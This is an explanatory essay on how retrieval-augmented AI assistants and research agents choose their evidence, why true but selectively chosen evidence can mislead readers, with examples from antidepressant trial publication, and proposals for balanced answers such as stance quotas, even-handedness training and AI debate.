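# How the choice of evidence before writing shapes the balance of AI-written arguments

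## How an AI system chooses its evidence before it writes

In retrieval-augmented generation, a program fetches documents relevant to a question and a language model then writes an answer from them. Without those documents, the model can draw only on its training, which goes out of date and which it sometimes supplements with made-up claims. Chat assistants with web search work this way, as do the "research agents" that return long reports with citations. When a question has one agreed answer, the choice of documents mainly affects whether the reply is right. If the question is contested, with real arguments on more than one side, the choice also affects which side the reader sees.

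Suppose a parent asks such an assistant whether schools should ban smartphones during the school day. Most of what people have written on the question is excluded before the assistant starts its reply, at steps the parent does not see.

### From the question to five documents

The search may not use the parent's words. In the simplest of the three search modes that Microsoft describes for developers, the model forwards the question unchanged and answers from the top-ranked sources. In other systems the model writes the queries itself. Google's documentation for its Gemini models shows "Who won the euro 2024?" becoming two queries, "UEFA Euro 2024 winner" and "who won euro 2024". The rewording makes no difference for that question, but it might for the parent's, because "school phone ban exam results" and "school phone ban emergencies" would bring up different writers, probably with different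 views.

Source filters then limit what the search can find. These are rules or circumstances that keep whole sources out before ranking begins. Some are deliberate. For example, OpenAI's web search tool for developers accepts up to 100 permitted or 100 blocked domains, and a sample in its documentation, for a question about a diabetes drug, allows PubMed and the World Health Organization and blocks Reddit, Quora and Wikipedia. Other filters are unintended, such as paywalls and sites that turn away automated readers. In *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026) logged every step that an agent built on the model MiroThinker-30B took on BrowseComp, a test of hard-to-find facts. Anti-scraping defences stopped 392 of the agent's 4,666 steps.

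What remains goes to the retriever, the component that scores every document in a collection against a query and returns the highest-scoring ones. Some retrievers count shared words. Many compare embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and the network that produces it places texts with similar content close together. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity. Treat each list as an arrow from a common origin, multiply the two lists number by number, add up the products, and divide by the lengths of the two arrows:

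cosine similarity = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)

The result is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles. With embeddings of only two numbers, and invented documents, the parent's question might come out like this:

| Text | Embedding | Length | Product with the question | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The parent's question | (3, 4) | 5 | | |
| Study reporting better exam results after a ban | (4, 3) | 5 | 12 + 12 = 24 | 24/25 = 0.96 |
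| Head teacher's essay against bans | (5, 12) | 13 | 15 + 48 = 63 | 63/65 = 0.97 |
| Review of phone batteries | (4, −3) | 5 | 12 − 12 = 0 | 0 |

The study and the essay disagree about the policy but score almost the same because both are about phones in schools, while the battery review scores much lower. A retriever is meant to sort texts by topic in this way, and the calculation doesn't account for which side a text is on. Real embeddings contain more numbers than the ones in this example. *Factual Yet One-Sided* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2026), an experiment on contested questions, used a retriever with 1,024 numbers per text and scaled every vector to length 1, so the sum of products was already the cosine.

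A second step, the reranker, often reorders or reselects the documents the retriever returned. It commonly uses a model that reads the question and a document together, which would take too long over a whole collection. In *Topic-Level Fairness in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Park, Rong and colleagues (2026) describe a typical chain in which the retriever returns 30 documents and the reranker scores each of them and passes on the five with the highest scores. They note that developers conventionally train both components on relevance labels, which are judgements of whether a document bears on a query.

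The system then keeps only a few documents, often five, and pastes this selected set into the model's input beside the question. In the undefended version of Yang and colleagues' system, the retriever searched roughly 52,000 documents, ranked the best 50, and passed the top five to the model, so a document ranked sixth had no effect on the answer. The instructions told the model to answer in three to five sentences, use only the retrieved documents, and ground every substantive claim in them. Such instructions guard against made-up claims, but as Yang and colleagues point out, the more faithfully a model follows its documents, the more likely it is to reproduce their balance of opinion.

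### Agents that search many times

A single pass of this kind takes seconds, and a research agent makes many of them. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey of the field, finds that such systems are converging on one cycle of planning, retrieving, reading, updating and synthesising. In Yu and colleagues' formal description, the agent has a history of everything it has done and seen, and at each step it chooses whether to run a search, open a page or stop. Their MiroThinker agent averaged between 42 and 62 steps per task, depending on the benchmark.

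How much an AI system searches depends on the task, the system and its settings. Anthropic's *Web search tool* page gives one to three searches for a single-fact query and ten or more for a comparison. *DeepStress* (2026), which fed agents deliberately degraded documents, found large differences between systems, and agents built on GPT models searched far more when set to a high reasoning effort. Sharma and Suchdev (2026), in *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities*, asked two agents to compare Microsoft and Alphabet as businesses and recorded 450 queries over 36 runs, an average of 12.5 per report. The agent built on an OpenAI model opened documents, searched inside them, and cited an average of seven sources per report. The agent built on an Anthropic model cited 35 sources, but it wrote from the search results without opening any pages.

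More citations did not mean a more consistent set of sources. Any two of the Anthropic agent's reports shared only 5% of their sources on average, while 94% of the OpenAI agent's citations were to the same nine documents, mostly filings by the two companies being compared. Readers would see a respectable list of references in either agent's reports.

When an agent searches repeatedly, what it reads early affects what it looks for later. *Search Shapes Conclusions* (2026) models a run as a chain in which the history so far influences the next query, the choice of document and the decision to stop. In one of Sharma and Suchdev's runs, for example, the agent's queries included "Microsoft Alphabet credit rating AAA Moody's S&P 2025", which already contained the top grade. The finished report put Microsoft's credit at the very top of American business and cited a web page that listed its AAA ratings.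 Sharma and Suchdev note that this does not prove the search caused the conclusion.

A controlled experiment provides better evidence on early documents. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, built small fictional worlds with known answers and had ten models search them. In one test they changed only the order of the first results page, placing a document that supported the wrong answer either before or after one that supported the right answer. Putting the misleading document first raised the rate of wrong answers by 8 to 66 percentage points in the nine models where they detected an effect. When they instead gave the models all the evidence in full, without any searching, order made no detectable difference for nine of the ten. The searching agents were also limited to three tool calls and saw only short snippets until they opened a document,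 so searching alone may not explain the difference. But real agents also work from snippets and under limits, so the result is hard to dismiss.

When an agent stops searching also matters. Yu and colleagues had GPT-5 judge the runs of a smaller model, GPT-5-mini, on the XBench-DS benchmark, and GPT-5 judged that the agent had stopped too early in 75 of 100 tasks. Those tasks were factual questions. On the parent's question, an agent that stops once its first few sources agree may never find the objections.

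### Twenty documents and five places

A collection might contain 20 documents relevant to the parent's question. Fourteen support the claim that schools should ban smartphones during the school day, six oppose it, and the system can select up to five.

Stance means whether a text supports, opposes or is neutral on a stated claim. It always needs the claim: the head teacher's essay opposes a ban and supports leaving the matter to teachers. Yang and colleagues turn stance into a number by counting a supporting text as +1, a neutral one as 0 and an opposing one as −1. The stance score is the average:

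stance score = (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ) / n, where each v is +1, 0 or −1

The whole collection scores (14 − 6) / 20 = +0.4. A selected set of four supporting documents and one opposing document scores (4 − 1) / 5 = +0.6, and three against two gives +0.2. Since the collection has no neutral documents, no set of five can score +0.4, so even a perfectly fair selector can only approximate the collection's balance.

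Random selection doesn't reliably preserve the proportions either. Of these 20 documents, 14 are supporting and six are opposing. There are 15,504 ways to draw five of them, and 2,002 of those draws, about 13%, contain only supporting documents. In roughly another 13%, opposing documents are the majority. A ranking isn't random, but with only five places, even an unbiased procedure can leave out a side that has nearly a third of the documents.

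Yang and colleagues apply the same formula to answers. They had a separate model label the replies to 210 contested questions, then averaged the labels. They left out refusals and blocked replies, because counting those as 0 would have made them look neutral. The score describes a tendency across many answers, and a single supportive answer is not a fault. The score is also coarse, since a set of five neutral documents scores 0 and so does a set with two supporting, two opposing and one neutral. Finer measures of balance exist to distinguish such cases.

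### Where a one-sided answer comes from

If the assistant's reply recommends the ban and mentions no objection, the cause could be the collection of sources, the selection of evidence from it, or the model's own leaning, and each needs a different fix.

The collection's balance here is +0.4 before any search begins. Research collections are often more even. *ConQRet* (Dhole, Shu and Agichtein, 2024) drew its documents from ProCon.org, a site that sets out arguments for and against, and had about 17 relevant documents per side for each training topic. On the open web, no editor pairs the two sides, and source filters may further reduce the documents on one side.

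Selection adds its own tilt when the selected documents differ in balance from the collection they came from. *Search Shapes Conclusions* measures this by fixing a pool of candidate documents in advance and comparing the pool's average evidence score with the average for the documents the agent opened. If the parent's assistant drew five supporting documents from the pool of 20, the average rose from +0.4 to +1.0, and selection accounts for the 0.6 difference. The method measures selection only relative to that pool. *Search Shapes Conclusions* acknowledges that the pool's average is not a guide to the whole web or to the truth of the matter.

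The third possible source is the model's own leaning, measured as the stance score of its answers when it has no documents. Training can leave a model inclined to one side, and if the documents point the same way, readers cannot tell from the finished answer whether its slant came from the model or the documents. Park and colleagues studied gender rather than opinion, but they separated retrieval from generation, and their results show why inspecting the documents is not enough. They asked questions to which a named man and a named woman were both correct answers, then counted how often the system gave only one of them. The woman's Wikipedia article reached the top five more often on eight of nine topics, yet the system still favoured the man on four of the nine. They conclude that the disparity arises in both retrieval and generation, so correcting the documents alone leaves whatever the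 writing model adds. Their main writing model was a small one from 2024, and the size of the effect may well differ in current systems.

Telling whether an AI agent fails in selecting evidence or in writing from it requires a record of the whole run. Xiao and Yu kept one while testing what happens when the user suggests a wrong hypothesis at the start. GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy fell by 43.5 points, and the share of its runs in which the search turned up any contrary document fell by 55.5 points, so the model had largely stopped finding the evidence. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 15.2 points of accuracy, but its searches turned up contrary documents no less often. It failed later, in opening or using those documents, so a better search engine would not help it.

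None of the usual steps explicitly selects for stance. The retriever scores documents by how close their content is to the query, the reranker scores them by relevance, and the system keeps the highest-ranked ones. In newer versions of Anthropic's search tool, the model can also write code that filters out irrelevant results before it reads them. The settings that Anthropic and OpenAI give developers cover domains, the user's location and limits on how much the tool searches or returns, but not stance. Some systems penalise documents that resemble those already chosen, but they judge resemblance by content too.

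Some instructions do address disagreement between sources. The default instructions in *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), a test of search agents, tell the model to prefer reputable sources and to note where sources conflict. This helps when the model already has conflicting sources, but it does not tell the model to look for them. Dhole and colleagues found that the standard instructions for reranking with a language model do not distinguish supporting from opposing documents, and wrote new ones that do. They wanted to collect the best material for one chosen side at a time.

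## Why true statements can mislead once they have been selected

A reader who sees only documents chosen to support one side can end up badly wrong, even if every document is accurate. For instance, documents against a school phone ban could fill all five places in the selected set, even though only six documents oppose a ban and 14 support one. A set chosen this way is filtered evidence, meaning true evidence that reached the reader through a process that favours one conclusion. Probability theory gives a fairly clear account of how to weigh such evidence when the reader knows how the filter works, but readers rarely know this.

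### The clever arguer

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, imagines a clever arguer hired to sell a box that may or may not contain a diamond. By law, the arguer must make only true statements but may leave facts out. The box has a blue stamp, which is evidence of a diamond because boxes with diamonds are more likely than empty ones to have blue stamps. But a box has many features, so an arguer who can choose which to mention will nearly always find some favourable ones. A buyer who treats each as a chance discovery will end up believing whatever the arguer wants.

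Yudkowsky's solution is for the buyer to update on both the stamp and the fact that someone following a certain rule chose to mention it. The rule matters as much as the stamp, as it does in the Monty Hall puzzle. One of three doors hides money. A contestant picks door 1, and the host opens door 2 to reveal an empty room. The contestant sees the same empty room whatever rule the host follows, but the odds depend on the rule. If the host always opens an empty door that the contestant did not pick, door 3 now has a two-thirds chance of hiding the money. If the host opens door 2 regardless of what is behind it, doors 1 and 3 are equally likely. If the host opens a door only when the contestant has already picked the money, switching is a mistake.

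*Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her* (Davis, 2019) shows that the same true report can support opposite conclusions, depending on how its contents were selected. A coin lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, and both cases are equally likely at the start. Someone flips it ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. If the reporter would have described those three flips whatever they showed, each head doubles the odds that the coin favours heads. The odds become 8 to 1, a probability of 0.89. If the reporter mentions every head and no tails, the other seven flips must have been tails, so the odds become 1 to 16, a probability of about 0.06. Davis argues that a listener who knows the reporter's rule is never misled by it, while one who has the wrong idea of the rule can be badly misled. More flips make this worse, because even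 a coin that lands heads 99% of the time will produce about 100 tails in 10,000 flips, and someone could report only those to argue that it favours tails.

It is hard for a listener to know the rule a speaker uses to select evidence. *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard* (Abram Demski, 2020) gives a mathematical reason why even an idealised listener can't always reason correctly about it. Demski's listener believes that the speaker is honest, gives some probability to every pattern of statements that a computer program could produce, and never assigns a claim and its negation probabilities that add up to more than 1. Demski shows that no program could calculate the beliefs of a listener who met all of these seemingly modest requirements. In the worst case, the listener would have to work out everything the speaker will ever say. The result doesn't rule out good approximations,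 and in practice people rely on rough guesses about why someone is telling them something.

### Three findings out of ten

Suppose that ten findings bear on a hypothesis. Each supports it with probability 0.6 if the hypothesis is true and 0.4 if it is false, independently of the others. A selector looks at all ten and shows the reader three supporting findings whenever there are three to show. By Bayes' rule, the reader should multiply the odds on the hypothesis by a likelihood ratio:

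likelihood ratio = P(what the reader sees, if the hypothesis is true) / P(what the reader sees, if it is false)

A naive reader treats the three findings as a random sample. Each is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false, so together they multiply the odds by 1.5³, or about 3.4. A reader who started at even odds would now give the hypothesis a probability of 77%.

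A reader who knows that the three findings were selected from ten asks instead how often the selector could have found at least three that support the hypothesis. The probability is 0.988 if the hypothesis is true and 0.833 if it is false. The ratio is about 1.19, which raises a 50% probability to 54%. The three findings are weak evidence because the selector could usually have found them even if the hypothesis were false.

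It still proves something. Had the selector come back with fewer than three, the ratio would have been 0.012/0.167, about 0.07, and even odds would have fallen to 7%. A clever arguer who makes a feeble case has given the listener good reason to doubt it. The evidence also gets stronger as the selector's task gets harder:

| Supporting findings the selector aims to show | Naive ratio | Ratio for a reader who knows the filter |
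|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 3.4 | 1.19 |
| 5 of 10 | 7.6 | 2.3 |
| 7 of 10 | 17.1 | 7.0 |

Seven supporting findings out of ten are hard to come by if the hypothesis is false, so they carry real weight even from a salesman. This is the case against throwing filtered arguments away. Yudkowsky warns that "it was filtered" can become an excuse to ignore anything unwelcome. People who already know the best arguments on their own side have no reason to assume that more are hidden, and should take a contrary argument seriously. Those who are hearing about a question for the first time, from one side only, have much more reason for caution. (Courts try to cope by letting two opposed parties choose the evidence.)

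The number of findings that exist matters as much as the number shown. With 30 findings instead of ten, the selector could produce three supporting ones more than 99.99% of the time whether or not the hypothesis was true, so an informed reader would learn practically nothing from seeing them. Someone reading an AI-written answer is usually in a similar position, seeing a handful of sources without knowing how many the system passed over.

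Readers often don't know whether a selector was involved. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that a selector or a random draw produced the three findings. A random draw gives three supporting findings with probability 0.216 if the hypothesis is true and 0.064 if it is false, a likelihood ratio of 3.38. Averaging these probabilities with the selector's gives a ratio of 0.602/0.448, or 1.34. A 50% chance of selection removes most of the findings' evidential weight because a selector is much more likely than a random draw to produce three supporting findings.

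### Antidepressant trials and the journals

Usually nobody can count the evidence that was left out. Antidepressant trials are an exception, because drug companies must register with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) every trial they intend to use in an application for approval. They state beforehand how they will measure success, and they submit the results afterwards. Turner, Matthews and colleagues obtained the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients, and looked for the matching journal articles (*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, 2008).

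| FDA's judgement of the trial | Trials | Article agrees with the FDA | Article presents the trial as positive, against the FDA | No article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |
| Total | 74 | 40 | 11 | 23 |

A doctor who read all 51 articles would have found 48 positive trials, or 94%. In the FDA's files, 38 of 74 trials were positive, or 51%. Two kinds of selective reporting contributed about equally to the gap. If the 51 articles had all agreed with the FDA, 37 of them, or 73%, would have been positive, so missing trials account for the rise from 51% to 73%. The rise from 73% to 94% came from 11 articles on trials where the result that the researchers had said in advance they would judge the drug by was not statistically significant. These articles presented a different, positive result as the main one,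 and nine of them left out the original measure altogether. Collecting every published article on these drugs would therefore not correct this second half of the distortion.

The drugs also looked stronger than they were. Turner and colleagues measured effect size as the difference between the drug and placebo groups divided by the spread of patients' scores. The average was 0.31 in the FDA's data and 0.41 in the journals, an increase of about a third. The drugs did work better than placebo on average, but selection exaggerated how much better. Turner and colleagues could not determine whether authors and sponsors had failed to submit the unfavourable trials or journals had rejected them.

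Selective publication of antidepressant trials has since become less severe. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, repeated the analysis with 30 trials of four newer drugs. All 15 positive trials were published in journals, and seven of the other 15 were published in a form that agreed with the FDA. For the older drugs, the figure comparable to those seven of 15 was three of 36 in the 2008 count and four of 37 in the 2022 count. Selective publication inflated the average effect by 0.05 for the newer drugs, compared with 0.10 for the older ones, and the inflation disappeared when the analysis included only doses that the FDA had unambiguously approved. Turner and colleagues think that laws and journal policies requiring registration played a major role in the improvement, though they can't separate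 the effect of these from that of the bad publicity antidepressant makers had received.

Most fields have no equivalent of the FDA's files. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) cites a comparison from psychology in which 96% of ordinary papers reported positive results, compared with 44% of Registered Reports, which journals accept before anyone knows the outcome. Selection may not explain the whole 52-point gap, since researchers may choose Registered Reports for riskier ideas, but it could explain much of it.

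### What an AI review inherits

*AutoSynthesis* (2026) describes a system that carries out an entire meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of many studies' results. It plans the search, gets papers from scientific databases, extracts the numbers and calculates a combined effect. If such a system had only the journal articles on Turner's 12 drugs, in which 94% of trials appeared positive, it could do every step correctly and still arrive at a combined effect of 0.41 instead of 0.31.

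In *Dead Science Walking*, Chauhan (2026) argues that AI systems will amplify the literature's bias toward positive results. Chauhan defines a "null result gap" as the share of published hypotheses reported as successful minus the share that are true or replicate. The estimate for psychology is 0.92 − 0.36 = 0.56. In Chauhan's account, three stages then multiply the bias. Retrieval favors supporting papers because they resemble a query phrased around the hypothesis, models smooth mixed results into a confident story during writing, and model judges reward fluent and novel claims during automated review. With multipliers of 1.4, 1.3 and 1.2 for these stages, the bias grows by a factor of 2.18.

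That last number deserves little trust. Chauhan chose the multipliers as rough translations of findings from related research and presents them as first-order estimates. Multiplying the psychology gap by 2.18 also gives 1.22, but a difference between two shares can't exceed 1, so Chauhan calls the result an index. The mechanisms are plausible, but the size of their combined effect is unknown. Lee makes a similar argument about the training of language models and proposes asking them to predict the outcomes of completed clinical trials to see whether they expect too many successes, but has not run the test.

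The most direct test of AI searches had less alarming results. For *Use of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Platforms to Support Searches in Evidence Synthesis Studies* (2026), Sousa‐Pinto, Bognanni and colleagues used a systematic review they had already completed, which covered 32 trials of mometasone, a drug for allergic rhinitis. In November 2024 they asked three AI search platforms, Elicit, Scispace and Scite, to find the same trials. Together, the platforms found 18 of the 21 trials published as full papers with a digital identifier, and none of the other 11. Nine of those 11 were unpublished trials whose results were available in trial registries.

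The AI platforms missed about half the mometasone trials, but this made the drug look only slightly better, whereas Turner's evidence suggested a larger distortion. For nasal symptoms in seasonal allergy, the trials they found gave an average improvement over placebo of 0.98 points, against 0.95 in the full review. All four pooled estimates shifted in the drug's favour, but by much less than their margins of error. A missing trial changes an average only if its result differs from those of the remaining trials. Turner's unpublished trials had an average effect of 0.15, against 0.37 for the published ones, whereas the mometasone trials that the platforms missed seem to have resembled those they found. The missing trials did make the estimates less precise. Yet for nasal symptoms in seasonal allergy, the standard grading scheme would have rated the evidence "high" instead of "moderate", before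 any allowance for publication bias, because results varied less across the smaller set of trials.

Even a capable reader, human or AI, often can't tell from the available studies what was left out. The usual tool for detecting missing studies is a funnel plot, which charts each study's result against its precision. Small studies should scatter evenly on both sides of the average, and a gap on the unfavourable side suggests that some never appeared. Xing, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging AI for Meta‐Analysis*, simulated collections of studies, deleted the least favourable studies from some collections, and showed the plots to two models. GPT-4o recognised the bias in only 40% of the biased collections, and reported bias in 36% of the unbiased ones. These are old models, and newer ones may well do better, but Xing and colleagues note that people who judge funnel plots by eye do no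 better than chance either. Turner's group wrote in 2008 that no known test could reliably detect or rule out selective reporting.

The relabelled results cause further difficulty for systems that read abstracts or search snippets instead of whole papers. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy of treatments* (2018) traces 105 antidepressant trials, including Turner's 74, from the FDA's files to publication. Of the 52 trials that the FDA did not consider positive, 25 were published, and ten of those were reported as positive. Five of the other 15 had abstracts that called the treatment effective. Researchers call this spin, and it also occurs in research on other treatments. *Caught in the Web of Words* (2025) cites a study that found it in about 60% of a sample of abstracts for trials whose main result was not significant. An assistant that summarised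 such an abstract faithfully would repeat the spin.

### When every study is real

In the antidepressant case, somebody withheld results or made them look better than they were. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) shows that an audience can reach a false conclusion even if scientists publish all their results and report them honestly. Its model is based on the tobacco industry, which in 1954 sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy makers a pamphlet that emphasised independent research favourable to smoking.

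In the model, treatment A works half the time. Treatment B works slightly more often, say 55% of the time, but the scientists don't know whether it is slightly better or slightly worse than A. In each round, every scientist who favours B tries it on a number of cases, and then all the scientists update their beliefs by Bayes' rule on their own results and their neighbours'. Policy makers run no studies. They start out doubtful about B and hear from some of the scientists and from a propagandist, who searches all the scientists' results and passes on only those in which B did badly.

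If B works 55% of the time and each study has ten cases, B succeeds in fewer than half the cases in about 26% of studies. Twenty scientists testing B would therefore produce about five such studies a round for the propagandist to show policy makers. In many of the simulations, the scientists all became nearly certain of the truth while the policy makers became nearly certain of the opposite.

Weatherall and colleagues describe the process as a tug of war. On average, a policy maker's belief in B changes each round according to

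new belief = Y_P × Y_S × old belief

where Y_S, the pull of the scientists, is always above 1 and Y_P, the pull of the propagandist, is always below it. If the product is below 1, a longer scientific debate leaves the policy makers further from the truth. Policy makers do better when they listen to more scientists and when the difference between the treatments is large. Large studies help them too. With 100 cases per study, about 13% of studies would come out against B, and with 1,000 cases fewer than one in 1,000 would. More scientists, on the other hand, can make things worse. If each policy maker still listens to the same few, the extra studies mainly give the propagandist more to choose from.

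The policy makers in this model are naive readers, as in the ten-findings example, because they treat the propagandist's studies like any others. They may also count a study twice if they receive it from both a scientist and the propagandist. Weatherall and colleagues reran the model without the double counting and found the propagandist weaker but still effective. They mention that policy makers could also allow for the propagandist's selection when they update their beliefs, but leave this to future work. A policy maker who knew the propagandist's selection rule would escape most of the harm, so the model shows how selection affects a trusting audience. Experiments are needed to test whether language models also take selected evidence at face value.

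Another version replaces the propagandist with a well-meaning journalist who is the policy makers' only source, which is closer to the position of a search assistant. The journalist tries to be fair by passing on one study for each side every round. The policy makers still moved towards the truth, since the studies favouring B were on average a little stronger, but they never did better than with two studies picked at random, and often did much worse. Weatherall and colleagues add that people who write literature reviews can unintentionally mislead in a similar way, because they have to choose what is significant and will rely partly on their own beliefs.

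### Filters that nobody intended

The calculation for the ten findings uses only the probability that the reader would see these findings if the hypothesis were true and the probability if it were false, so motive doesn't affect the result. A paywall that hid seven findings would mislead a reader exactly as much as a salesman who left out the same seven.

Correcting for the paywall is harder, though, because few people could guess which side's evidence it hides more of, whereas a buyer knows which way a salesman leans. In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, a test from November 2026, five AI tools searched for the 102 articles behind an existing review of a weather pattern called the Spanish plume. The paper advises researchers to check where a tool was blocked and whether some publishers' journals or older articles are missing. But an article's publisher and age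 don't show what it concludes. Suppose the parent's assistant can open 13 documents, seven in favour of a phone ban and six against. With those same 13 documents, the full collection would have a stance score of +0.4 if the sites that blocked the assistant held seven more in favour, and about −0.26 if they held six more against.

Comparing sources may also fail to reveal selective reporting. Davis notes that if a few people with bad intentions report selectively, their reports will differ from everyone else's and a careful reader can discount them. If the selection comes from pressures that act on everyone, honest people included, all the reports lean the same way and the reader has nothing to compare them with. AI systems that search the same index or read the same journals are in the second position. A parent who asked three assistants the question and got matching answers might have found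 a consensus, or the assistants might all have drawn on the same skewed selection of evidence.

Davis's partial remedy is to disclose the filter, since readers who know the rule can correct for it. That works for a blocklist, which somebody wrote and could publish, but it helps less when nobody has noticed the filter. According to *Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026), which compared reviews written with different amounts of AI help, the choices that shape such a review may be invisible to its writer as well as its readers. To disclose such a filter, someone would first have to record the documents that the search found but could not open, and even that record would omit any documents the search never found.

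## Four views on how to get a balanced argument

Disclosing how evidence was filtered leaves readers to correct for the filter themselves. Other proposals try to produce an argument that needs less correction. Some researchers would change which documents the model receives, while AI companies mostly train and instruct the model to write in a balanced way. Researchers who study AI oversight would have a second model argue against the first. Scholars of journalism and some philosophers question whether balance is the right aim, because giving two sides equal space can also mislead readers.

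Suppose that the parent's assistant has five documents in front of it and all five favour a phone ban.

### Correct the selection

The simplest argument for starting with the documents is that a model can't report a source it never received. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation Must Move Beyond Factual Grounding to Represent Diverse Opinions*, Agrawal, Nakkiran and colleagues (2026) argue that even a model trained to respect many viewpoints will write a biased answer from biased documents. They blame the assumption behind most search systems that every question has a correct answer and that the search should converge on it. The assumption suits a question about the US corporate tax rate, but not one about what small business owners think of tax policy. The owners disagree, so reading more of them should give a more accurate picture of the disagreement instead of removing it. Statisticians call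 uncertainty epistemic if more evidence would remove it, and aleatoric if it comes from real variation.

Agrawal and colleagues turn this into a quantity that a system should make as small as possible:

loss = coverage gap + α × fidelity gap + β × largest group gap

The coverage and fidelity gaps are both distances from the opinions in the population, the first to the opinions in the selected set and the second to those a reader would infer from the finished answer. The last term measures how badly the selected set represents the opinions of the worst-represented demographic group. α and β are positive weights. Current systems can't minimise this loss directly, so it serves as a statement of the goal.

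They use the Wasserstein distance, which is the least work needed to turn one distribution into another. In the parent's collection, 70% of the documents support a ban (+1) and 30% oppose it (−1). To turn five supporting documents into that distribution, 30% of the weight has to move from +1 to −1, a distance of 2, so the Wasserstein distance is 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. With four supporting documents and one opposing, only 10% has to move, so the Wasserstein distance is 0.2.

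Yang and colleagues add that the usual safeguards miss this kind of bias. Fact-checking finds no errors, and an answer that faithfully restates one-sided documents can still score well on standard tests of quality. Telling the model to be fair doesn't supply the missing documents either. Their remedy is a stance quota, applied by a program between the retriever and the writing model. The program labels the stance of the 20 highest-ranked documents and picks two supporting, two opposing and one neutral, looking further down the ranking if there aren't enough of any kind. It uses a small classifier for the labelling, so the system needs no extra calls to a large language model and no retraining of the retriever or the writer. Anyone can check the balance by reading the five documents and counting the sides, which is much easier than finding out why a model wrote what it did.

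*Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues, 2026) also leaves the retriever unchanged. Earlier researchers had changed the balance of retrieved documents by retraining the embedding model, which takes a new dataset and repeated experiments. Zhao and colleagues instead use a reranker to control which side's document appears at each position. They measure how the document at each position affects a writing model's answers, then choose the most relevant documents that keep the overall predicted bias of the answers within a limit. If the writing model leans left, the reranker can give it more documents from the right. A developer could therefore compensate for the leaning of a model that only its maker can retrain, although Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that selection may not fully correct a strong leaning.

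### Correct the writer

A model trained on a large share of public writing almost certainly has objections to school phone bans in its training data, even if none of its five documents mentions them. If the documents all agree, the model could list what opponents usually argue and search again for their best sources. One advantage over a quota is that nobody has to define the sides in advance, so the model could find a position that is neither for nor against, such as a ban for younger pupils only. Another is that a model that writes fairly is useful even when it answers without searching.

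The two companies that have published most about this make balance the model's responsibility, though neither presents this as a theory of search. In the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, its rules for how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) forbids the assistant to steer users through "selective emphasis or omission of certain viewpoints". The assistant should present the strongest arguments for each position, and by default it must not deliberately withhold information that would materially change the user's understanding. When a user in one example asks whether to buy a company's shares, the assistant offers to look up analysts' reports and make a case for each answer, which comes close to a search for both sides. OpenAI bases these rules on the user's autonomy, since it regards forming opinions as a core part of a person's identity.

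OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes how the company tests its models against these rules. One of its five kinds of bias is "asymmetric coverage", which means emphasising one perspective, or leaving others out, when several are legitimate and the user hasn't asked for only one. The definition covers selective evidence even when each fact is correct, so it would apply to Yudkowsky's clever arguer. The tests leave out web search because separate systems handle retrieval and the choice of sources, but those systems most need testing if the aim is to correct the selection of evidence.

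Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) sets a similar standard. It says that Claude, Anthropic's model, should treat opposing political views with equal depth, engagement and quality of analysis. Claude should also be able to pass the Ideological Turing Test, which means describing each side's views in a way that side would recognise and support. The parent's assistant would fail this test if it only noted that "some people disagree", because a head teacher who opposes the ban would not accept that as the case against it.

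Anthropic pursues this standard in two ways. It uses the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before each conversation, to tell Claude to be even-handed, though it admits that the prompt is not foolproof. In character training, it rewards the model for replies that fit written traits. One trait is to answer so that nobody could identify the model as conservative or liberal. To check the result, Anthropic sends the model pairs of requests from opposite political positions and has another model compare the replies. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would earn a low score.

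Anthropic kept to this position in *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), which again asks for equal depth and rigour and traces the principle to the constitution, the document that sets out the company's intentions for Claude. In October, the company reported on a week's sample of 250,000 conversations in *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026). Requests for advice on how to vote made up only about 0.01% of US conversations, and people more often asked for things like a candidate's position on an issue. If that is typical, a one-sided choice of facts may matter more than an openly partisan recommendation.

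Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic promises that every product built on its models will be balanced. OpenAI lets developers instruct a model to answer from one side of a debate, and notes that the user may not know about the instruction. Anthropic doesn't require developers who build on Claude to follow its even-handedness standard.

### Add an opponent

An opponent has more reason to look for another objection than a model told to be fair does, because finding one can win the debate. *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), by Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, bases an oversight method on this incentive. Two AI systems answer a question and take turns making short statements. A human judge then decides which system gave the most true and useful information, and that system wins while the other loses. The method is meant for questions the debaters know more about than the judge does.

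In one of their examples, a person asks where to go on holiday. One system suggests Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The person doesn't have to think of the passport or the faster service, because each system has a reason to mention what the other left out.

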